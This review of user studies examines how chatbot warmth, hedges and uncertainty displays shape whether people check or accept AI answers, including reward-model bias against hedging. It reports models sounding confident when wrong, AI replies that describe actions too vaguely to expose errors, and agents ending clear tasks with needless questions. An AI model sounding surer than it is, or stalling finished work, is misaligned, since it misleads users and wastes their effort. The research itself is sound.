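Participants in most of these experiments had to decide immediately, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let people check whatever they liked. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a reply from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the replies were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web, ask the chatbot more questions, visit other sites or consult another AI. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

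Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and half got a warm one. The warm chatbot's replies had the same content but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth did not change how often people checked and had no clear effect on the accuracy of their final answers, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. According to the researchers' statistical model, an otherwise average participant would accept roughly 35% of wrong answers from the neutral chatbot and 53% from the warm one.

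Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect of warmth was significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030). But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), so there is little reason to think warmth affects trust in right and wrong answers differently. Warmth probably makes people slightly more trusting in general, as length does, but the evidence for this is weak because the effect was not significant across all answers together (p = 0.077).

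Ordinary websites were the most popular source for checking the chatbot's answers. People tended to use them either all the time or not at all. 82 participants opened at least one for every question, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers.

More than half of the participants wrote that they checked answers under certain conditions, and a common reason was that an answer sounded wrong. But they checked right and wrong answers about equally often, so their impressions can't have been much use. This was partly because the researchers had edited the right and wrong replies to have a similar structure and had chosen common misconceptions as the wrong answers. The sample was also unusual, because many people dropped out when asked to install the extension.

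Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which made them more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Participants who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" did not check more, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and there was no clear sign that they were less accurate when it was right.

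Visiting more non-AI websites to check answers made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy. Those who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict, because current models answered most easier ones correctly. One question was which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many web pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. A participant who doubted the chatbot's wrong answer of "Asian elephants" and searched the web could easily have found a page that seemed to confirm it.

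## What "I'm not sure, but…" does to readers

Most of the wrong replies in those experiments were worded plainly or confidently, so people who wanted to check selectively had to find their own reasons for doubt. A hedge gives readers a reason to doubt, and in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how they respond to it. They had 404 people in the United States answer medical questions with or without replies from an AI search engine, and registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

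Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people could not answer from memory and that search engines did not answer directly. Participants could use any source. The AI's replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and included links. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong, so anyone who always agreed with the AI would score 50%, the same as guessing.

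One group had no AI and another saw only plain replies. For the other two groups, a hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the replies, which were otherwise unchanged. One of these two groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers randomly chose which replies to hedge, regardless of whether the replies were right.

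The table gives the researchers' estimates for each group, which allow for differences between people and between questions.

| | No AI | Plain replies only | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
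| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Says they used the AI's answer | – | 77.3% | 64.8% | 72.3% |
| Says they used the AI's links | – | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% |
| Says they searched the web | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

Compared with plain replies, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which chance could explain. The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in how long they took or in their use of sources.

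People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest. Nearly all of them searched the web, while few people who saw an AI reply did. The assistant was wrong half the time, however, so this result is weak evidence about assistants that are usually right.

Participants probably overstated how much they read. In the raw data, they reported using the AI's links on 64–72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked a link on only 31–35%. One participant explained that a link's title was enough proof if it agreed with the AI.

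### How a random hedge can help

These hedges were unrelated to whether the AI was right, yet people who saw the first-person ones were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When the AI was right, they answered 90.2% of questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for people who saw only plain replies. When the AI was wrong, they answered 47.8% correctly, compared with 33.0%. These rates are equivalent to an AUC of 0.69 with first-person hedges and 0.61 without.

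The extra information probably came from checking. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34% of the questions with a hedged reply and 23% of those with a plain one. Even a randomly placed hedge can prompt a reader to look something up and catch an error.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. The group without AI, a rough guide to what people can find out for themselves, correctly answered 77.9% of the questions that the AI got right and 64.7% of those it got wrong. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, a person who ignores them all and searches will be right about 71% of the time, while one who accepts them all will be right 50% of the time. If only 5% are wrong, the person who searches will be right about 77% of the time and the one who accepts them all 95%. The two do equally well when about a quarter of the answers are wrong.

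The hedges had a milder effect than this because readers often kept the AI's answer anyway. When the AI was wrong, first-person hedges raised readers' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and impersonal hedges raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the AI was right, first-person hedges lowered readers' accuracy from 92.9% to 89.2%, and impersonal hedges lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. The next table shows estimates, based on these rates, of how accurate readers would be if the AI made fewer mistakes.

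| Share of AI answers that are wrong | First-person group: plain → hedged | Impersonal group: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 68.3% → 70.6% | 63.8% → 65.6% |
| 30% | 78.1% → 78.0% | 76.2% → 72.6% |
| 15% | 85.5% → 83.6% | 85.5% → 77.8% |
| 5% | 90.4% → 87.3% | 91.7% → 81.3% |

With few wrong answers to catch, a random hedge mostly makes people abandon right ones. First-person hedges would stop helping once fewer than about 31% of the answers were wrong, and impersonal ones below about 43%. (The paper's text gives 92.2% where its chart gives 92.9%, which would lower the first threshold to 26%.)

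The table compares hedged and plain replies seen by the same people. Hedging looks better when the first-person group is compared with the plain-reply group, because the first-person group was slightly more accurate even when the AI was right. On those figures, hedges would not reduce accuracy at any error rate, but the advantage was less than two points, too small to rely on. A needless hedge also does less harm when the right answer is easy to find, because the reader loses only the time it takes to look.

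Hedges that appear only on wrong answers avoid this problem. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), such hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34%.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. People's agreement and accuracy differed significantly between first-person hedges and plain replies, but not between impersonal hedges and plain replies. This doesn't show that the two kinds of hedge differed significantly from each other, and on accuracy they didn't. The clearest difference between them was in people's willingness to use the system in future, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedges, 3.36 after impersonal ones and 3.25 after plain replies.

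Comparing plain and hedged replies within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect on agreement. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain replies and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a statistically significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" mainly affected the reply it appeared in. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the "I'm not sure" group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the "It's not clear" group and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of groups of about 90 to 100 people, and the "I'm not sure" group may have included more careful people.

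If the explanation is right, which phrase is better depends on how well the assistant hedges the answers that are likely to be wrong. General wariness is useful when an assistant is often wrong without warning. When the hedges are well placed, readers should doubt the hedged answers and keep trusting the rest, which is closer to how people responded to the impersonal hedges.

Participants' explanations suggest they understood the two phrases differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed them to conflicting information or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). A reader who thinks nobody knows the answer has less reason to look for it elsewhere. A few participants suspected other motives, such as avoiding legal liability or seeming more human, which gave them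 no reason to check the answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar design but showed uncertainty through scores or highlighting. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. No display reliably improved participants' accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check outside sources less.

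The difference from Kim's result may come from the format or the questions. The scores also came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept answers in which it was confident and wrong. Their experiment therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the finding about first-person hedges.

### Plain statements sound confident

If readers took a plain statement as neutral, an assistant could leave out hedges without misleading anyone. Zhou and colleagues tested whether readers do this by asking 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries. Each person saw only the beginnings of 106 replies from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's…", and chose each time whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

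Participants relied on nearly 90% of replies with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's…", and on nearly 90% of plain replies, such as "The answer is…". After about 90% of hedged replies, they chose to look up the answer. Rathi and colleagues cite later work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners. In their own experiment, bilinguals relied on plain replies somewhat less in French and German than in English.

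The setup exaggerates the effect of a hedge, because participants had only the opening phrase to judge by and could look up the answer without penalty. Kim's participants could read the whole reply, and their final answers still matched 71–73% of the AI's hedged answers.

Readers may also miss a tentative tone when it is spread through a longer reply. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. The chatbot was confident in eight and tentative in seven, but participants generally thought it sounded confident in both groups. Tone had little influence on whether they would follow the advice. The evidence is only suggestive, because an AI wrote the conversations and the researchers did not test the same advice in both tones, so a tentative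 reply may have seemed confident because its advice was obviously sensible.

### Raters mark down hedges

People's preferences also affect how often assistants hedge, because developers use those preferences to train assistants through RLHF. Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of a preference against hedging at each stage of this process.

In four public datasets in which raters compared answers, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. When raters compared a hedged answer with a plain one, they chose the hedged answer 9% less often. Expressions of certainty gave no advantage over plain statements, so raters seemed to dislike doubt rather than want extra confidence.

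That comparison can't show why raters rejected the hedged answers. Models tend to hedge more when they are wrong, so those answers may have been worse in other ways. This is less of a problem in the researchers' test of a reward model, which used simple replies about capital cities that differed in their opening phrase. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to avoid hedges whether or not it knew the capital.

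RLHF seems to make models hedge less and express more certainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without RLHF used more hedges than strengtheners, and the reverse was true of versions with it. But developers may have changed other parts of the training too.

Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) put expressions of uncertainty in front of answers and found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. Developers who want assistants to hedge can use the paper's correction, which reduced the bias in every model tested.

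### How much doubt readers want

People sometimes prefer an AI that expresses some uncertainty. In a 2025 experiment, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a game where players guess which words on a board a one-word clue refers to. An AI helped them, expressing low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the AI's advice was accurate.

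The game may favour mild doubt because players can judge for themselves whether a suggested word fits the clue. Phrases such as "It could be" encourage them to reconsider, which can help. Reconsidering would not help someone check an answer about the capital of Palau if they had never heard of the city.

Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty. A moderate tone may well be a good default, but if an assistant used it for every answer, readers couldn't tell good advice from bad from its wording.

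Strongly worded doubt can also make people ask more questions. In a Chinese experiment, 547 people discussed a disputed scientific topic with a language model (*人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应*, "Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction," 2025). When the model expressed high uncertainty, they had less trust in the model and its information, but they had longer conversations with more turns. That looks like curiosity, though questioning the same model further is a weaker check than consulting another source.

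Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid frequent hedging, since Kim's participants were less willing to use a system that kept writing "I'm not sure". One complained that the system was too non-committal to trust.

### Learning what a hedge is worth

These reactions could change as people get used to an assistant. Zhou and colleagues tracked such changes over 50 rounds of the capitals game, with a new group of 25 people for each version. This time, participants saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each round whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

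In one version, every right answer had a strengthener and every wrong one had a hedge. People made the correct decision in 97% of rounds. The share of hedged answers they relied on fell with repetition, from 7% in the early rounds to about 1% after 20 rounds. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which somewhat inflates these results.

The other two versions of Marvin used misleading wording in five of the first 20 rounds. In those five, the overconfident version used strengtheners on wrong answers, and the underconfident version hedged right ones. In the last 30 rounds, the wording matched correctness. Someone who always followed the wording would decide correctly in 75% of the first 20 rounds, so lower scores there were largely unavoidable. Participants scored 76% with the overconfident version and 66% with the underconfident one.

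In the later rounds, the wording was perfectly reliable. People who had earlier seen needless hedges recovered fully, making 98% correct decisions, but those who had seen confident mistakes reached only 86%. The second group had also become less sure what hedges meant. They relied on 9% of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the comparison group.

People had good reason to become suspicious, because a third of the answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds were wrong, although Zhou and colleagues describe the mismatches as minor and there were only five errors in all 50 rounds. The last 30 rounds were reliable, but the experiment ended there, so it can't show whether the suspicion would have faded with more practice.

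Other evidence suggests that people can learn to correct for misleading signals. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's reported confidence score to predict whether its answer was right. They improved with practice, even when higher confidence meant that the answer was more likely to be wrong. But they saw numbers rather than phrases, and they had many chances to learn. Outside a study, someone who asks an assistant for a capital city may never find out that the answer was wrong.

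### Do readers stop noticing hedges?

Researchers often worry that people will ignore hedges if they see them all the time. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), which recommends hedged directions for navigation assistants, warns that repeated warnings may tire users and that constant hedging may make them distrust reliable directions. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern about standard AI disclaimers and adds that some users may trust the system more because they take the disclaimers as a sign of honesty.

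People could come to ignore hedges for two reasons. They might stop noticing a familiar phrase, as they do with computer security warnings. Or they might notice it but learn from experience that hedged answers are usually fine. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and hedges at random. A user who looks up ten hedged answers has a 60% chance of finding that all ten were right, and could sensibly decide that checking is a waste of time. If 30% of the hedged answers were wrong, that chance would be only 3%. Hedging the answers that are more likely to be wrong would therefore prevent the second problem, though perhaps not the first.

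Direct evidence on hedges is scarce. Rathi and colleagues found that bilinguals were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese, where hedges are common, than in English. This is consistent with people giving less weight to hedges they see often, but it reflects a lifetime of conversation in each language and may have more to do with politeness than with AI. In Zhou's experiment, perfectly placed hedges became more effective over 50 rounds, but a single session with feedback is very different from months of ordinary use.

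*Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, with a browser extension that warned ChatGPT and Claude users about risks during their own conversations. These warnings were separate from the answers rather than hedges within them. Week-to-week changes could also have come from what people were using the chatbots for, or from knowing that the study was about risk. The paper calls for longer trials to see whether people keep paying attention once the warnings are no longer new.

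## Hedges placed by the experimenter and hedges chosen by the model

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which answers to hedge. Kim's team placed hedges regardless of whether the answers were correct, and Zhou's team put them on every wrong answer in one version of its game. A real assistant has to place hedges without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley compared hedges they placed themselves, using the correct answers, with hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty.

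### A puzzle played through messages

Their participants judged an AI's moves in a two-player puzzle. The Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks, and the Worker has 24 patterned pieces, many of which look alike. The Helper writes an instruction such as "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left", and the Worker places a piece and replies. A Helper who can't see the board can judge only from this reply whether the Worker chose the right piece.

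The researchers took the conversations from their earlier experiment, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), in which people played with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Pairs solved fewer puzzles when the Helper couldn't see the board. Human pairs usually make up for a hidden board by talking more, but here the AI Worker asked for clarification less often, and the human Helpers made fewer corrections. The AI's replies were often vague, and some repeated the Helper's description.

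In the new study, 210 adults in Britain read recordings in which the Helper was a person, the Worker was the AI and the board was hidden. The moves came from the first two puzzles, where the AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants took the Helper's role and could see the target pattern. For each move, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the piece was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They also chose whether to carry on, have the AI change the move, ask it to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction.

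Each participant saw one of five versions of the recordings:

- the AI's original messages
- the original messages plus a precise description of the piece the AI had placed
- the messages and descriptions, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones
- the original messages plus a view of the AI's board
- the messages and descriptions, with a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold

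The AI's moves were the same in every version. Only the wording, or the view of the board, changed.

### What people accepted

The table shows how often participants chose to carry on after right and wrong moves. The AUCs can be calculated from these rates because accepting a move is a yes-or-no decision.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | AUC | How confident the AI sounded |
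|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.50 | 85.5 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | 85.7 |
| Description and well-placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.69 | 58.5 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.67 | 83.3 |
| Description and model-chosen hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.55 | 56.6 |

People who read only the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. They gave the average move a 78% chance of being right, more than twice the true figure.

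A precise description added only about five words, but it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Suppose the Helper wants a pink piece with a clockwise spiral, and the AI's set also has a pink piece with a counter-clockwise one. "I've placed the pink spiral" is true of both pieces, so it can hide a mistake that "I've placed the pink counter-clockwise spiral" would reveal to anyone who can see the target. The AI sounded equally confident either way, so people must have been checking what it had placed rather than how sure it seemed.

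This works because the Helper already knows what the right piece looks like. A user who asks an assistant to book a train could similarly catch a wrong date in a precise confirmation, but someone who asks for the capital of Tanzania has nothing to compare the answer with. The descriptions in the study were also always accurate, whereas an assistant may describe its own actions inaccurately.

Adding well-placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell from 78.6% to 73.7%, which could be due to chance. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

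Some of the benefit came from moves without a hedge. People accepted 37% of the unhedged wrong moves, compared with 51% when they had only descriptions. They read each conversation up to the move in question, so a hedge on an earlier move may have made them check later ones more carefully. The study didn't test hedges without descriptions, so it can't show how well the hedges would have worked alone.

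People didn't enjoy the more informative versions as much. They rated the interaction's smoothness at 4.1 out of 5 with the original messages, where they couldn't spot errors at all, 3.3 with well-placed hedges, and 3.0 with the visible board.

### Why the model's own hedges misled people

To decide where the model would hedge, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 separately for the probability that the Helper meant each of the 24 pieces. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread:

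entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₄ ln p₂₄)

Entropy is zero if the model gives one piece a probability of 1, and 3.18 if it gives all 24 pieces the same probability. The researchers added a hedge when entropy was above 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces. They chose this threshold so that hedges would be about as common as wrong moves were in the original recordings.

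Participants understood these hedges. When a move came with a hedge, their rating of how confident the AI sounded fell from about 87 to about 34. The next table shows how the hedges affected their decisions.

| Move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with model-chosen hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged (29 moves) | 57% | 41% |
| Right but hedged (13 moves) | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong but not hedged | 56% | 62% |
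| Right and not hedged | 69% | 72% |

People became warier of hedged moves, which is appropriate if hedges are a good sign of error. But 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct moves, and people would have accepted most of those moves without the hedge. People also accepted slightly more of the incorrect moves that had no hedge, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

The hedges were placed only slightly better than at random. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves in the study.

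The model's probabilities contained some information about its errors. Across 554 moves from the full set of recordings, the probability it gave to the piece it had placed had an AUC of 0.65. On the 228 moves from the puzzles used in the study, the AUC was 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Entropy was also a weaker signal on GPT-4.1's moves in general, with an AUC of about 0.55. It measures how undecided the model is between pieces, not how much it doubts the piece it placed. The model chose its move and stated its probabilities in separate steps, so the two could conflict. If it had placed piece B but then gave B a probability of 0.1 and piece A 0.9, the 0.1 would be a clear warning, but the entropy would be only 0.33, far too low to trigger a hedge.

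When the researchers surrounded the right piece with similar-looking ones, the share of wrong moves rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy barely changed. The model often moved its highest probability to one of the similar pieces and stayed almost as confident, rather than spreading its probabilities over them. By contrast, as the researchers made instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77. A hedge based on entropy may therefore warn people about a vague instruction but not about a mix-up between two similar pieces.

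Model-chosen hedges were significantly worse than well-placed ones at helping people tell right moves from wrong ones. They also did worse than descriptions alone, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the study doesn't firmly establish that these hedges did harm.

### If the AI were right more often

The next table applies the study's acceptance rates to an AI that is right 36% of the time, as this one was, and to one that is right 90% of the time. It shows the number of good decisions per 100 moves, meaning right moves accepted plus wrong moves rejected. With well-placed hedges and 36% accuracy, people accept about 27 of the 36 right moves and reject about 41 of the 64 wrong ones, for a total of 67 (the parts add up to 68 because of rounding).

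| What participants saw | AI right 36% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 42 | 73 |
| Precise description | 56 | 75 |
| Description and well-placed hedges | 67 | 73 |
| Visible board | 68 | 65 |
| Description and model-chosen hedges | 54 | 59 |
| *Accepting every move* | 36 | 90 |
| *Rejecting every move* | 64 | 10 |

When the AI is right 36% of the time, well-placed hedges lead to far better decisions than the original messages, but only slightly better ones than rejecting every move. At 90%, they do no better than the original messages, and accepting every move beats all five versions. Compared with descriptions alone, well-placed hedges stop helping once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time. Model-chosen hedges stop helping above about 27%, and the AI was more accurate than that even in this study.

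But the same rates probably would not hold at 90% accuracy. Fewer errors would mean fewer well-placed hedges, and people would have less reason to doubt the other moves. They might also miss a larger share of the remaining errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer, but also raised fewer false alarms.

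People might also adjust with practice. In *Learning to Trust*, people who worked with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. But a perfect judge could have used that AI's confidence scores to be right 97% of the time, while the hedges the model chose in the puzzle gave people very little to learn from.

The count also weights both kinds of mistake equally. In the puzzle, someone who doubts a right move may lose only the time it takes to ask a question, while accepting a wrong one can spoil the whole pattern. At 90% accuracy, well-placed hedges would be better than descriptions alone if accepting a wrong move were more than about twice as bad as doubting a right one. For model-chosen hedges, it would have to be about 24 times as bad.

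All of these rates come from what people said they would do. Their choices didn't affect the game, and they never had to deal with the AI's next reply. Judgments and actions can differ, as *EduPanel* (2026) found when experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and with only 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised their own ratings about equally often, 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct assessment.

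The puzzle, which involves finding one of 24 patterned tiles, is also unlike most tasks people give an assistant. Each version had only 41 to 43 participants, and all the moves came from one older model.

### Can the placement be improved?

An experiment with programmers also suggests that the benefit of a warning depends on where it appears. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers to correct code written by an AI. Each programmer did one task without highlighting, one with highlights on the tokens the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens other programmers had most often changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters over the three tasks.

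Programmers took an average of 9.6 minutes with highlights based on the model's probabilities, 9.3 with none and 8.6 with highlights based on other people's edits. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. They changed 65% of the tokens highlighted because of other people's edits, but only 26% of those highlighted for low probability. A low probability often means that several choices would be fine, as with the name of a new variable.

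The helpful highlights were close to an answer key because the earlier programmers had corrected the same code. Like the well-placed hedges in the puzzle, they show how much good placement could help, but they don't show that a model can place them that well.

Training can make a model better at choosing where to hedge. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a small model, Mistral-7B, write ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as a listener, judged whether to accept each reply. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge mainly by the wording. They then trained the first model to prefer replies that were right and accepted, or wrong and rejected, and treated a wrong reply that the listener accepted as the worst outcome.

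Five people then judged answers to 100 new questions, excluding questions whose answers they already knew. The table shows how many of the remaining answers they accepted.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 | 0.54 |
| After training | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 | 0.70 |

The trained model's wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the well-placed hedges in the puzzle did, although no one told it which answers were wrong. It hedged more when it was wrong than when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December, gave the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and stated its confidence as 100%.

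The result comes from only five judges. The training also made the model decline to answer much more often, so part of the improvement may come from replies such as "I don't know" rather than from hedged answers. Still, the result suggests that model-chosen hedges can help if developers train the model to place them instead of using a threshold on a weak signal.

### Asking instead of hedging

When an instruction is ambiguous, the AI can also ask what the user means. The Helper in the puzzle knows which piece is right, so asking "Do you mean the clockwise or the counter-clockwise spiral?" could settle the matter in one reply. This only works when the user has the missing information, so it doesn't help when a user asks for Tanzania's capital and the assistant isn't sure of it.

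Poelitz and colleagues gave the recorded puzzle instructions to three models, which rarely asked for clarification instead of placing a piece. When the models saw the board and pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. With written descriptions instead, the figures were 1.6%, 8.8% and 23.8%. Nearly all of these requests were specific questions, and vague hedges appeared on fewer than 1% of turns.

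GPT-5's questions were partly well placed. With images, it asked a question on 22% of the turns where the AI in the original game had chosen a wrong piece, and on 11% of those where it had chosen the right one. With written descriptions, the difference was small and could be due to chance. The other two models asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether their questions were well placed.

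The pattern also appears in logs of conversations, where *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification. Newer models vary in how often they ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out something they want. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model did so in more than 5%.

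Questions, like hedges, need to be well placed. Agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions across all tasks. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were irrelevant to what the user wanted. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents sometimes ended a clear task with a question instead of completing it. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

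Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, express this trade-off as a score. An AI shop assistant has to work out which item a customer means. It gains 1 point for the right item, and loses 1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question it asks. If two jackets fit the description, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket scores 0.9. If only one jacket fits, asking first lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. Under these rules, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of choosing correctly by more than 5 percentage points.

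They also separated deciding whether to ask a question from writing the response. A language model drafts both a question and an answer, and a small additional component, trained on the scores, chooses which one to send. This method asked the right number of questions more consistently than two other training methods, without changing the language model.

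## Whether AI models hedge when they are likely to be wrong

In the puzzle, researchers decided when the AI would hedge by setting a threshold on its uncertainty. An ordinary assistant writes its own hedges, and often writes none. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT got 67% of these wrong, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge was in a wrong reply, about nine in ten wrong replies had no hedge.

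Hedging also barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones in the more recent models that Sadi and colleagues tested (an AUC of 0.56). A model's own confidence usually predicts correctness better, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, so much of that information seems to be missing from the model's wording.

### How sure an answer sounds and how sure the model is

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to measure this loss. They call a reply faithful if how certain each claim sounds matches the model's confidence in that claim.

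They first rate how decisive each claim sounds, meaning the probability a reader would give it after seeing only the reply. Google's Gemini Ultra model did the rating, and its scores for common hedges broadly agreed with how people read them. The researchers then estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question 20 more times. Confidence is the share of new answers that do not contradict the claim. Finally, they compare the two:

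faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims in the reply

One of their examples is a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The following numbers are invented to illustrate the scoring. The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and the hedged one 0.5. None of the 20 new answers contradicts the first claim, but two give another birth year, so the model's confidence is 1 for the first claim and 0.9 for the second. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the reply scores 0.8. Without the hedge, the gaps would be 0 and 0.1 and the score 0.95, so the measure penalises a needless hedge. If 12 of the 20 answers gave another year, confidence in 1961 would be 0.4. The hedged reply would then score 0.95 and the plain one 0.70.

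Models are confident in most of their answers, so a model that never hedged would do well on a simple average. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.9 where its confidence is 0.9 and about 0.1 where it is 0.1, so its average across the ten bands is 0.5.

Five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. They wrote no hedges unless the prompt asked for them. When the prompt asked for hedges, Gemini Ultra scored highest, at 0.70, and most scores stayed below 0.60. The models then hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent answers without hedging.

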